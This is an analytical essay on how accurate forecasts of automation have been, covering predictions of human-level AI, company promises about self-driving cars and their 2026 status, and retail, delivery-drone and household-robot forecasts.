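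The comparison of experts with non-experts, however, was based on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. The column that Armstrong and Sotala had used recorded how each forecaster reached a date, and its "expert authority" category contained 62 entries, the same as the number of supposed experts. That category included experts who gave no reasons, as well as outsiders who relied on what experts told them. Experts who offered a model or an argument were counted as non-experts. Moravec, Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil therefore appeared in both groups, while Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counted as an expert. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed the error and pointed out that Grace had found it because the data were public.

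By then, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) had repeated the conclusion that experts are poor judges of AI timelines. Part of the case for this still holds after the correction, because people who give dates fifty years apart cannot all be nearly right, regardless of who counts as an expert.

Predictions do differ when forecasters are grouped by what they work on. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey summaries and other unsuitable entries, and added some missing predictions, which left 65. Among those made since 2000, the median year by which AI became more likely than not was 2033 for researchers working specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI) and 2051 for other AI researchers. The median was 2030 for the six futurists and 2101 for the six people who fitted none of these groups. These differences don't show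 which group is more accurate. AGI researchers may predict earlier dates because they know more, or because people who think AGI is near are more likely to work on it.

Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions whose dates had passed had a similar spread of time horizons to the whole set, and inferred that newer predictions probably shared the old flaws. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this does not follow. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, three people forecast AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By 2005, two of the ten-year forecasts and one of the twenty-year forecasts have failed, but none of the thirty-year ones has. Failed forecasts are mostly short because long ones have not had time to fail. If the failures have the same mix of short and long forecasts as the whole set, the newer forecasts must differ from the older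 ones.

### Is human-level AI always twenty years away?

The saying is not literally true. Only 36% of the predictions in the original database were for dates 16 to 25 years ahead, and the median distance in the re-analysis was 30 years. After Grace found the error, Armstrong recounted the predictions by group and still saw a tendency to choose dates 10 to 25 years away. Such dates made up 54% of the AGI researchers' predictions and 47% of the futurists', but only 27% of those by other AI researchers. Across all groups the share was again 36%, but this window was one and a half times as wide, so the evidence for a cluster near twenty years is weaker than it first appeared.

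The data better fit a looser version of the saying, that the predicted wait never shrinks. AI Impacts found similar waits in predictions made before and after 2000, and little correlation (0.13) between a prediction's date and its predicted wait. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so there was little time for a change to show.

The limited evidence from before 1980 is conflicting. All six public predictions from that period were shorter than the 30-year median, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. But when the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 63 people in the early 1970s, their median answer was fifty years. The survey apparently offered no choices between twenty and fifty years, so the figure is rough, but it came from ten times as many people. It suggests that the famous optimists of the period were not typical of their field. In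 later data, survey respondents also gave dates roughly a decade later than similar people did in public statements. People who expect AI soon have more reason to announce it, which may explain the gap.

Even if forecasts always put AI the same number of years away, that would not prove that forecasters were careless. Someone who believes that AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year should expect a 50% chance of its arriving within twenty years, which puts their median forecast twenty years away. If AI has not arrived a decade later and they still believe in the same yearly chance, their median is again twenty years away. This view is coherent if they have learned nothing in the meantime about how close AI is, but it is harder to defend if they also claim that the field has made steady progress towards it.

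## Self-driving vehicles

Companies have announced dates for self-driving cars since 2012, and most of those dates have passed. That makes driving a better test of automation forecasts than machine intelligence, for which few forecasters named an event that anyone could check. Agrawal and colleagues reviewed the record in September 2022 and found that no forecast of mass deployment had come true. Driverless taxis have since spread to more than a dozen American cities, so some forecasts that had failed by 2022 have come true late. Most of these forecasts looked less than ten years ahead, so they are short-range.

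### Levels of automation

People use "self-driving" for cars with very different abilities. SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides them into six levels. At Level 0 a person does all the driving. Level 1 systems control either steering or speed and Level 2 systems control both, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. A Level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, and the driver may look away but has to take over on request. A Level 4 car never needs a person to take over, but it works only within limits, such as a mapped area or mild weather. A Level 5 car has no such limits.

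Waymo's taxis are Level 4. John Krafcik, then the company's chief executive, said in 2018 that Level 5 would never exist. Yet 11 of the forecasts Agrawal and colleagues found in papers and reports gave a date by which Level 5 cars would work or be available to the public.

### Sixty-seven timelines and 36 company forecasts

Agrawal and colleagues searched four databases, read 633 papers and reports in full, and found 100 that gave dates for automated passenger cars. Most had taken their dates from someone else, so the same year in several papers might have come from one person's guess. Tracing the dates to their origins left 67 timelines from 43 sources.

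Six of these forecasts, published between 1967 and 1997, were about automated highways, which would use equipment in the road to run cars as little as half a second apart. The forecasters expected the technology to exist within about ten years and the public to be using it after 24 to 35 years. In 1997 the US Department of Transportation shifted its focus to the vehicles, and the highways never opened to the public.

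Of the other 61 timelines, eight were for capability, 27 for commercial availability and 26 for market share. The median predicted wait was 5.5 years for a working self-driving car and six years for one that people could buy or hire. Both are much shorter than the twenty years that people were predicting in the 1960s, the 1980s and the late 1990s, according to the technology researcher Jameson Wetmore.

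Agrawal and colleagues also collected 36 company forecasts from news articles and press releases. The median forecast was 4.5 years ahead for private cars and 3.5 years ahead for taxi and delivery fleets. The search was not systematic, so forecasts that attracted attention may be overrepresented.

One analysis concluded that companies were more optimistic than researchers and government agencies, whose median forecast was a wait of about six years. Much of that gap may come from differences in the level of automation each group was forecasting. Eight of the 27 availability forecasts in the literature were for Level 5, with a median wait of 13 years. The median was five years for Level 4 and four years for forecasts that could have meant either level. When forecasts for similar levels are compared, the researchers were about as optimistic as the companies.

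The finding that nobody had met a mass-deployment timeline also rests mostly on short-range forecasts, because most longer-range ones had not yet reached their dates. Agrawal and colleagues marked 23 of the 36 company forecasts as unrealised. Nearly all of the other 13 had dates still to come, as did 23 of the 26 forecasts of market share. The failed AI predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's database were mostly short-range for the same reason. The 23 failed company forecasts are also not independent, since six were Tesla's. Even so, 23 failures and no successes is a very poor record, especially as many of these companies were forecasting their own products.

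### Five companies' promises

In 2012 Google expected self-driving cars to be commercially available before 2017, but nobody could buy one by then. If taxi services count as commercial availability, the forecast was about four years too early, because Waymo opened its Phoenix service in 2020. In 2014 Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project, predicted that self-driving cars would be ubiquitous by 2019, so his son would never need a driving licence. They were still not ubiquitous in 2026.

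Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted in January 2016 that by 2018 a Tesla would be able to drive from New York to Los Angeles with no driver. The company also promised a coast-to-coast demonstration for 2017. As these dates passed, Musk and Tesla set new ones: "true" autonomy in 2019, a taxi service run by Tesla owners in 2020, and Level 5 technology by the end of 2021.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026) that Tesla's first safety report on its taxis counts miles driven without a safety monitor since 22 January 2026. As late as August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported only that the Austin fleet appeared to be fully autonomous. Even the January date is four to eight years later than the dates Musk and Tesla gave, and a taxi service in a few cities is less than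 they promised.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, promised in 2017 a "commercial launch at scale" in cities by 2019. In 2022 it got permission to charge for rides in parts of San Francisco. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, by the roboticist Brooks (2026), reports that GM suspended the service in late 2023 after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and disbanded the company in December 2024. Cruise will therefore never fulfill its promise, even late, so the forecast has no timing error to include in an average.

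In 2017, Ford and its partner Argo AI planned to have Level 4 cars in production for ride-hailing by 2021. After missing that date, Ford planned to launch a commercial service in Austin in 2022. In October 2022, it gave up on fully self-driving cars and took a $2.7 billion charge.

Honda came closest to keeping its promise, which was also the least ambitious. In 2017 it planned to mass-produce a Level 3 car by 2020. It began leasing one in Japan in March 2021, only a few months late, but made 100 of them. Mercedes-Benz had also promised a Level 3 car for 2020, and put one on sale in Germany in May 2022. Agrawal and colleagues marked both promises as unrealised, which is fair for mass production and for the United States, the market they studied. If small batches and foreign sales count, both promises were met late.

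### Forecasts due since September 2022

Eight more of the 36 company forecasts had come due by the end of 2025.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, 2012: driverless cars commercially available | 2022 | true of taxi rides, false of cars for sale |
| Motional, 2020: automated taxis with Lyft in major US cities | 2023 | missed; Las Vegas only, with safety staff aboard |
| Pony.ai, 2021: automotive-grade production of its fleet | 2023 | about two years late |
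| Aurora, 2019: self-driving taxis on the road | 2024 | came true through other companies |
| Continental, 2016: automated cars available on motorways | 2025 | came true |
| Nissan, 2016: driverless car commercially available | 2025 | missed |
| Honda, 2017: "production-ready" Level 4 car | 2025 | missed |
| Renault-Nissan and Microsoft, 2017: driverless taxis | 2025 | missed by the partners, though other companies ran them |

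The forecasts that came true were about what would be on the roads, regardless of who put it there, while most of those that failed were about the forecaster's own products. This is partly because an industry-wide forecast comes true if any company succeeds, not just the forecaster's. Eight cases are too few to measure the difference, but they show that judging a technology by companies' broken promises can make it seem more delayed than it is.

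Intel's forecast is the only one of the eight with a ten-year horizon. Urmson's second forecast, made in 2019 when he was running Aurora, was also much more accurate than his first. He expected potentially thousands of automated cars on the road by 2024, and Waymo alone had 1,500 by May 2025.

### Driverless service in 2026

Waymo is by far the largest American operator. It provides more than half a million rides a week, according to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Hubbard calculated from regulators' data that California had about 357,000 rides a week in September. That is roughly 70% of the total. Waymo does not publish its fleet numbers, but Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg estimates that add up to more than 3,600 cars in ten metropolitan areas. Estimates that Brooks cites for August 2025 add up to about 1,800 cars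 in five areas.

Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, counted 15 American cities with Waymo service at the end of October. The company's figure in November was 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). By either count, Waymo has kept the promise that Brooks recorded in January, to go from five cities to ten during 2026. It will probably miss a bolder promise. In February, when it served six metropolitan areas, Waymo said new funding would help it expand into more than 20 additional cities during the year (Hong, 2026). It had added about nine by the end of October.

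Tesla's service had reached eight cities in Texas, Florida and California by early November, according to 界面新闻's *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务已在美国8个城市运营* (2026). Tesla had 1,507 driverless vehicles registered in Texas in mid-November, compared with Waymo's 1,321. But a company can register a car long before the car carries passengers. Waymo's registered total is more than twice the Texan fleet that the Bloomberg estimates imply for September.

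Tesla and Waymo are much further apart in miles driven. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, reports that Tesla drove 558,000 miles with no safety monitor aboard in its best week by October, while Waymo averaged 3.9 million miles a week in the second quarter. In Austin alone, Tesla's best week slightly exceeded Waymo's spring average.

Tesla has also moved faster than Brooks, a prominent sceptic, expected. In January 2026 he judged that the Cybercab, Tesla's planned taxi with no steering wheel, was "years away from any realistic deployment". Members of the public were riding in Cybercabs in Austin by September. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* reports that the model was also operating in Dallas by early December.

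Amazon's Zoox runs vehicles without steering wheels in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. At the start of 2026, its rides were free but open only to people who had applied. That summer, Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that the San Francisco service had grown but was still "not really available to the public".

The Chinese company Baidu reported that its Apollo Go service was present in 30 cities by October and drove about 34 million kilometres autonomously in the third quarter (杨, 2026, *百度Q3财报*). Not all 30 can have a commercial driverless service, because Baidu is only running tests in London and Hong Kong. Driverless trucks began commercial work later than taxis. Aurora started hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in May 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck maker's request.

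These fleets are tiny compared with what forecasters expected by 2030. Most of the market-share forecasts in Agrawal and colleagues' review put automated cars at 10–25% of all vehicles by then, and nearly all of them were for Level 4 or 5. Brooks puts the number of cars in the United States at about 260 million, so 10% would be 26 million. The estimates for Waymo and Tesla's Texas registrations total about 5,100, or one car in 50,000. That number would have to grow about 5,000-fold in four years to reach 26 million.

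### The dispute over remote staff

These figures count a car as driverless if the driver's seat is empty. Brooks argues that companies promised cars that would drive themselves, whereas Waymo relies on three groups of people. Customer agents deal with problems that passengers report. Remote staff look at a car's camera images and can tell it to ignore a dead traffic signal or to turn left instead of right. Gig workers close doors that passengers have left open. Brooks keeps a list of twenty predictions that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and in his judgment none has come true.

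A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how much the service could depend on remote staff. Waymo designed its cars to treat unlit signals as four-way stops, but the cars sometimes ask a person to confirm. They passed more than 7,000 unlit signals that day, and requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, so stopped cars blocked busy junctions. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, takes a similar view to Brooks. "It is not autonomous driving," he told Sataua, but "highly automated".

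In 2018 Brooks predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He later acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early, but he did not count it, mainly because remote staff were still involved. He also found it less flexible than a human driver about where it would stop. The published prediction contained no condition about remote staff, and critics say he changed the criterion.

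The SAE standard supports the critics on this point. Under its 2021 edition, a Level 4 car is still Level 4 if a person remotely gives it advice while it continues to drive itself. The standard calls this remote assistance and distinguishes it from remote driving, in which a person operates the car from elsewhere.

How often staff help the cars matters more than the label, because the economic case for driverless taxis depends on saving the driver's labour. Brooks wrote in January that people believed staff helped every few miles. Hubbard's data from the California regulator suggest a much lower rate, with 161,824 remote-assistance stops in the third quarter of 2026, or about one every 200 miles and four per 100 rides. If there are about 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles, as Bloomberg estimates, that is less than one stop per car per day. Staff may help more often than this if they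 also answer questions while cars are moving.

Brooks predicted that driverless taxis would reach 50 of the 100 largest American cities no earlier than 2028. He now counts services with remote staff towards the 50, but still expects to be right, because Waymo would have to grow about fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong.

It is more reasonable to count Waymo as fulfilling forecasts of driverless taxis, because people intervene only briefly, once per car per day, and so do very little of the driving. Brooks's case against counting it is stronger for forecasts that promised Level 5, or a family car that could go anywhere on its own. The choice greatly affects the measured error. Google's 2012 forecast was about four years too early if Waymo's first driverless service counts, and at least ten if it does not.

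### What delayed the cars

The best-documented technical cause is that cars that drive well most of the time still fail in unusual situations. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars keep meeting situations they have no script for, such as roadworks. Waymo started taking passengers on Californian freeways in November 2025, paused freeway rides nationwide in May 2026 after incidents in construction zones, and began to resume them in late July. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed construction area on Route 101. In a separate incident, another car tried to get round police vehicles holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and the company paused freeway rides nationwide again.

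This happened even though Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. Reimer cautions that Waymo's software and vehicles have changed over those miles, so the average may not describe its present cars. Even if the figure is right, a car can be safer than a person on average and still fail in a situation that most people handle easily, a problem that a forecaster who looked only at crash rates would have missed.

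Accidents and lost funding ended several programmes. Cruise closed after the accident in San Francisco, but Brooks adds that it had not been open about its safety problems. Ford stopped funding Argo. Uber and Lyft sold their self-driving divisions to cut costs during the pandemic, when demand for rides collapsed. The surviving programmes are still expensive to run. Hong reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, though these figures include other businesses.

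The evidence that regulation was a barrier is weaker. Agrawal and colleagues call the lack of a consistent legal framework the most critical barrier, and report that only 19 states had passed laws on testing by July 2022. Their evidence comes largely from other authors and from the industry, which has an interest in blaming regulators. Google's 2010 tests in California were legal because a safety driver was aboard, even though the state had no law on automated cars. Regulation has limited where companies can operate, as the freeway ban shows, but California imposed that ban because the cars had failed in construction zones.

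Explanations of why forecasters did not foresee these delays are mostly conjecture. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that financial interests biased the companies, and that researchers and agencies lacked current data and relied on the history of other technologies, but they tested neither idea. Nobody has measured how much sooner the cars would have arrived with more money or lighter rules. Waymo had Alphabet's money and a welcoming state government in Arizona and still started about four years after Google's date, so the main cause of its delay was probably the difficulty of the driving.

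## Automation in shops and order delivery

Nobody seems to have audited forecasts of retail automation the way Agrawal and colleagues audited those for cars. The evidence therefore has to come from individual cases, and it is easy to pick too many failures, because a company that scraps its robots attracts more attention than one that keeps using them. A fair selection has to include machines that came into wide use, such as warehouse robots. Nearly all the forecasts that give a date are short-range, and most are companies' plans for their own businesses.

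| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2013: delivery by drone | 2017–2018 | regular service began in December 2022 |
| Amazon, leaked in 2016: 2,000 grocery shops | 2026 | closed the last 57 in early 2026 |
| Amazon, leaked in 2018: up to 3,000 shops without checkouts | 2021 | never more than a few dozen |
| Kroger and Ocado, 2018: orders for 20 robotic warehouses | 2021 | eight opened, and three of them have closed |
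| Walmart, 2020: shelf-scanning robots in 1,000 shops | end of 2020 | about 500, then none |
| Primark's head of logistics, 2022: 60–65% of retail automated | 2025–2026 | impossible to grade |
| Amazon, 2024: twice as many outside shops with its checkout-free system | end of 2024 | came true by January 2026 |

Companies gave up on several of these plans, as GM did with Cruise, so there is no completion date from which to calculate a timing error. For those plans, the share of the target that the company reached is more informative.

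### Checkout-free shops

Amazon opened its first Go shop in Seattle in 2018. Shoppers took what they wanted and left, and a system of cameras and sensors called Just Walk Out charged them afterwards. That September, Bloomberg reported that Amazon was considering a large expansion. Mass Market Retailers' *As many as 3,000 Amazon Go outlets possible by 2021* puts the totals at ten shops by the end of 2018, 50 by the end of 2019 and perhaps 3,000 by 2021. Amazon never had more than a few dozen, about 1% of the 2021 figure, and Fortune (2026) reported in January that Amazon was closing the last 15.

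The plan came from unnamed sources, and Reuters' *Amazon considering opening up to 3,000 cashierless stores by 2021* (2018) says only that Amazon was considering it, so it counts for less than a public promise. Investors still took it seriously, and shares in the retailers Kroger and Target fell by 1–2% after the report.

An earlier leak contained a rare ten-year retail forecast. According to documents described by Fortune (2016), Amazon wanted 2,000 Fresh grocery shops in the United States within ten years. It opened the first in 2020 and closed the remaining 57 along with the Go shops. Even counting the 500 or so shops of Whole Foods, which Amazon bought in 2017, it reached only about a quarter of the target. But one of the two designs in the documents resembled an ordinary supermarket, so the forecast was mainly wrong about selling groceries rather than about automation.

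It is less clear how much of the work Just Walk Out did by itself. Theo Wayt writes in The Information's *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature* that in mid-2022 Amazon had more than 1,000 people in India whose jobs included labelling video to train the system and double-checking some purchases. Retail Insight Network quotes his figure of about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales, compared with Amazon's target of 20 to 50. That is at least 14 times as many reviews as Amazon was aiming for, though the share of sales that people checked may be below 70%, because one sale might need several reviews.

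Amazon (2024) denies that the system relies on people "watching from afar" and says staff do not use live video to produce receipts. This conflicts with Wayt's account less than it seems to, because Wayt did not claim that staff watched shoppers live. Amazon had also acknowledged to The Information that staff validated some purchases, disputing only the number of staff.

In 2024 Amazon removed Just Walk Out from most of the 47 Fresh shops that had it, according to *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*. It replaced the system with Dash Carts, trolleys that identify items and show a running total. Amazon says it made the change because people doing a big weekly shop want to see what they are spending, which Just Walk Out showed them only after they had left. Retail Insight Network blames the amount of human labelling, and both explanations may be right. When Amazon closed the shops, it said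 that it had not found the "right economic model" for a large expansion (Graziosi, 2026).

The system has done better in other companies' shops. In 2024 it was in more than 140 of them, in places such as stadiums, airports and hospitals, and Amazon expected to more than double the number of such shops that year. By January 2026 there were more than 360 in five countries, according to Chain Drug Review, so the forecast came true at most about a year late. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that Amazon also uses the system in the break rooms of more than 40 of its own warehouses. Customers in these places buy a few things in a hurry, so they care more about queues than about a running total. An auditor would therefore judge the technology a failure by the Go shops alone, but a success by whether people could buy a sandwich without a checkout.

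### Self-checkout

Self-checkout has spread much further, partly because the machine only reads barcodes and takes payment, while the customer does the rest. Fortune (2023) cites an industry survey in which 96% of retailers offered self-checkout and it handled 30% of transactions in 2021, almost double the share in 2018. Knowledge at Wharton cites another study in which self-checkout handled 55% of grocery transactions in 2022. Use is unlikely to have nearly doubled again in a year, so the two studies probably covered different shops or counted differently. A forecast that self-checkout would handle half of all transactions by 2022 could be judged right or wrong depending on which study the auditor picked.

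Self-checkout shifted the work of scanning and bagging to customers, who do it without pay while staff stand nearby to help them and watch for theft. A shopper in Virginia told Fortune she was working harder and should get a 5% discount.

Theft is the larger problem for retailers. ECR Group's *Self Checkout* estimates that a shop with half its transactions at fixed self-checkouts can expect losses 77% above the grocery average. If the average grocer lost 1% of its sales to theft and error, this shop would lose almost 1.8%. It would have to save about 0.8% of its sales in wages to offset the extra losses, and more to cover the cost of the machines. Self-checkouts may still be worthwhile, but a forecaster who counted only the savings on cashiers' wages would overestimate the gain.

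Some retailers have restricted or removed self-checkout, and the British supermarket chain Booths went back to staffed tills. But Scott Thompson, a trade editor quoted in Which?'s *Unexpected item in bagging area*, expected the larger British chains to invest more in self-checkout. RetailWire cites a forecast that the self-checkout market will grow from $2.54 billion in 2025 to more than $5 billion in 2030, or about 15% a year. Even if that forecast of retailers' spending proves right, it doesn't measure how much work the machines do.

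### Robots in aisles and warehouses

In January 2020, Walmart and Bossa Nova Robotics announced that robots that roamed the aisles checking stock would go from 350 shops to 1,000 by the end of the year. The robots were in about 500 shops when Walmart ended the contract that November, Retail Dive reported. They could do the job, but NACS's *Walmart Ditches Robots in Favor of People* (2020) reports that people got similar results. More staff were already walking the aisles to collect online orders, so they could also check the shelves at little extra cost. The pandemic had driven much of the growth in online orders, and Walmart could hardly have foreseen that in January. Walmart kept its floor-cleaning robots.

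Kroger's retreat from robotic warehouses was much more expensive. In May 2018 Kroger (2018) announced a partnership with Ocado, a British company that designs automated grocery warehouses, to identify up to 20 American sites over three years. In October Ocado (2018) went further and said that Kroger was "expected to order 20" over the first three years.

Eight of the 20 warehouses were operating in November 2025, when Kroger (2025) announced that it would close three. It expected a charge of about $2.6 billion, which it attributed to the closures and to the network's failure to meet financial expectations. According to Ocado's *Update on Kroger Partnership* (2025), Kroger then cancelled a planned warehouse in Charlotte and agreed to pay Ocado $350 million in compensation. Kroger has also delayed the 2026 opening of a Phoenix warehouse by two years, according to the investment firm Quilter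 Cheviot (2026). Even counting Charlotte and Phoenix, Kroger had reached only half of the 20 warehouses four years after the deadline for ordering them.

The robots picked groceries well enough. But such a warehouse is expensive and needs a minimum volume of orders to make money, according to *Don't hold your breath for robots' ChatGPT moment*, a Financial Times column in The Irish Times. Planning one can take three years, so the company has to predict demand long before it opens. Forecasting how many robotic warehouses Kroger would run therefore also meant forecasting how many people would order groceries near each one, and an error in predicted demand could make the warehouse forecast wrong.

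Kroger turned to delivery companies such as Instacart and DoorDash, whose self-employed workers collect groceries from ordinary shops. This was cheaper than automation because gig workers cost nothing when there are no orders, while an automated warehouse costs almost as much to own when it is half empty. Some retailers have still sold more without hiring more people. According to the same column, Walmart's revenue rose by more than $150 billion in five years while its headcount fell slightly. Higher prices must account for part of the increase.

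Robotic grocery warehouses have done better in densely populated countries. Ocado's *Half Year Results 2026* (2026) shows that its British online grocer increased revenue by 15% and made an adjusted pre-tax profit of £12 million, after a £17 million loss in the same period a year earlier. Ocado's technology runs 23 such warehouses worldwide, and 14 of them have robotic arms that pick items. The Dutch company Picnic has also made progress with a similar approach. In Canada, which is much less densely populated, the supermarket chain Sobeys has also closed warehouses. This fits the explanation that density matters, but there are too few cases to rule out others, such as better management.

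Warehouse robots have lasted longest at Amazon. By 2013 it had spent $750 million on Kiva Systems, whose robots bring shelves to the people who pick the goods (Robohub, *Jeff Bezos reaches for tip of UAS iceberg*, 2013). It was still extending its use of robots in July 2026, when *Amazon preps robotics-equipped sorting warehouse in Texas* (Stroh, 2026) reported on its next site. Amazon can design these buildings around the machines and keep shoppers out, so customer theft and dislike of a checkout system matter much less there.

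Online grocery ordering has grown even where the use of robots has not. Amazon's same-day delivery of fresh food reached about 2,300 American cities and towns by January 2026, up from roughly 1,000 the summer before. Kroger's online sales grew at double-digit rates for five consecutive quarters before it announced the closures. Software now takes the order and the payment, but people still fetch and deliver much of the food. Someone who predicted in 2018 that online grocery shopping would boom, and that robots would fill the baskets as a result, would have been right about the boom but largely wrong about the robots.

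### Delivery drones

On 1 December 2013 Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, showed a television interviewer a drone that he said could deliver a package of up to five pounds within half an hour. He said customers could not see it before 2015, the earliest the Federal Aviation Administration could produce rules. He thought even that was probably a little optimistic, but that "four, five years" was possible. Business Insider India's *Bezos On Amazon's Delivery Drones* (2013) prints this exchange but opens by saying the service could be operating by 2015. This presents the earliest date Bezos thought possible as a forecast, which would make him look about three years more optimistic than he was.

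The forecast of four to five years meant drone deliveries by the end of 2017 or 2018. Amazon made a trial delivery to a customer in England in December 2016, so the forecast was slightly too cautious about capability, but it was much too optimistic about deployment. Amazon had still not introduced the service in September 2020, according to History of Information's *Amazon.com and UPS Envision Eventually Delivering Packages Via Drones*. Regular deliveries began in December 2022, in one town in California and one in Texas. That was nine years after the forecast, about 1.8 to 2.3 times as long as predicted.

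That year Wurmser forecast in *Robots Haven't Taken Over Retail—Yet* that growth in drone delivery would accelerate over the next three years. Amazon's service has since grown a great deal from almost nothing. Garland (2026) reported in *Amazon to expand drone delivery reach sixfold this year* that Amazon's drones had delivered hundreds of thousands of packages in 2026 by August. Amazon planned to serve nearly 500 cities and towns by the end of December, six times as many as in August.

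Wurmser also recalls that Bezos mused in 2015 about drones becoming as common as mail trucks. They are still far less common, and Amazon's drones carry well under one in a thousand of the billions of packages it delivers each year in the United States.

### Forecasts for the whole industry

Forecasts about retail in general are harder to score than plans to open a specific number of shops. In a Deloitte survey cited by Which?, between 60% and 70% of 100 retail executives expected "reduced or no checkout" to be a typical part of customers' lives within five to ten years. The survey dates from about 2023, so the forecast has not come due. It was already true when the executives answered if "reduced" covers self-checkout, but if it means shops like Amazon Go, these are still far from typical, with only a few hundred locations.

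The boldest industry-wide forecast came from Mark Shirley, head of logistics at the clothing chain Primark. In late 2022 he told Reuters that about 40% of retail was automated and that this could rise to 60–65% within three to four years, according to RetailWire's *How much more automation is on the way, and how fast?*. That period has now ended, but nobody can grade the forecast because it does not specify what the percentage measures, and the possible measures differ widely. The share of retailers offering self-checkout had passed 65% before Shirley spoke. The share of grocery transactions at self-checkouts was 30% or 55%, depending on the study. The share of Walmart's shops with shelf-scanning robots had peaked at about 11% and fallen to zero. Shirley may have been thinking of warehouse work, but a grader would still have to choose between tasks, hours and packages, and measure the same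 thing in both 2022 and 2026.

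## Service robots in homes, care and public places

A service robot does useful work for people outside manufacturing, such as cleaning floors or carrying meals around a hospital. Forecasts of service robots can be as hard to score as Mark Shirley's forecast of 60–65%, because "robot" can mean a disc that vacuums the carpet or a machine that cooks, tidies and helps someone out of bed. Companies now sell tens of millions of simple household robots a year. Versatile household robots, which RAND's panel expected by 1990 at the latest, are still not in wide use.

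### Forecasts for the home

Joseph Engelberger, who co-founded the first company to sell industrial robots, argued in his 1989 book Robotics in Service that robots would move from factories into hospitals, homes and elder care. His next company built HelpMate, a robot that carried meals and medicines along hospital corridors. Hospitals bought it, but it did one kind of job on wide, level floors, and a general helper for the home is much harder to build.

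In *A Robot in Every Home*, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates (2007) compared robotics with the computer industry of the mid-1970s and imagined robots becoming "a nearly ubiquitous part of our day-to-day lives". He gave no date. If robotics developed as fast as computing did, robots would reach the position in the late 2030s that computers held in 2007, so the comparison has not yet been proved wrong.

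An illustration in the article showed five household robots for cleaning floors, mowing lawns, folding laundry, dispensing food and medicine, and keeping watch. Floor cleaners and mowers have since become ordinary consumer products, but laundry folders have not. Gates was right that most household robots would do one job each instead of resembling mechanical people. He also thought robots would quite likely play an important role in physically helping the elderly, but they do not yet play such a role.

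Gates's optimism rested partly on falling prices. A laser range finder that had cost about $10,000 a few years earlier cost about $2,000 by then, and computing power had become thousands of times cheaper since 1970. These trends helped the makers of robot vacuums, but Gates could not work out from them how much computing power, or what sort of hand, a robot would need to fold a shirt.

The article also reported two national forecasts. One came from South Korea's Ministry of Information and Communication, which hoped to put a robot in every home by 2013. This was a policy goal more than a prediction, and the country missed it by a wide margin. South Korea had about 18 million households in 2013, which equals five years of worldwide robot floor cleaner sales at the 2015 rate of 3.6 million a year. Many homes there still have no robot, so the wait is already almost three times as long as the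 ministry hoped.

The Japanese Robot Association's long-range forecast put the personal robot industry at more than $50 billion a year worldwide by 2025, up from about $5 billion. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, counted almost 34.2 million consumer robots sold in 2025, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Those robots would have had to sell for nearly $1,500 each to bring in $50 billion. The average price in 2018 was about $225, based on IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2019 Service Robots* (2019), which valued that year's 16.3 million personal and domestic robots at $3.66 billion. At that price, sales in 2025 would have been worth about $7.7 billion, or 15% of the forecast. Prices may have risen since 2018, but they would have to be more than six times as high for sales to match the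 forecast.

That comparison is rough because the two organisations probably counted different things. The IFR's total for 2018 is lower than the Japanese association's $5 billion baseline from more than a decade earlier, even though companies were selling far more robots by 2018.

### Vacuums and care robots

The IFR's own forecasts looked only about four years ahead, but they are easier to check because they predicted numbers of machines. In *Worldwide investment in industrial robots up 17% in 2004* (2005), the IFR and the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) counted about 2.1 million household and entertainment robots sold by the end of 2004 and forecast another 7 million by the end of 2008. RobotShop Community's *Nearly 9 million robots in the world* cites a later IFR figure of 7.3 million service robots in 2008. If both figures cover the same kinds of machine, the increase was about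 5.2 million, three-quarters of the forecast.

A later forecast was too low, if anything. In December 2016, IFR's *31 million robots helping in households worldwide by 2019* forecast sales of around 30 million floor-cleaning robots from 2016 to 2019. Companies sold more than 11.6 million in 2018 alone. Even if sales in 2016 and 2017 only matched those of 2015, and sales in 2019 only matched those of 2018, the four-year total would be 30.4 million. The market was growing, so the real total was probably well above that.

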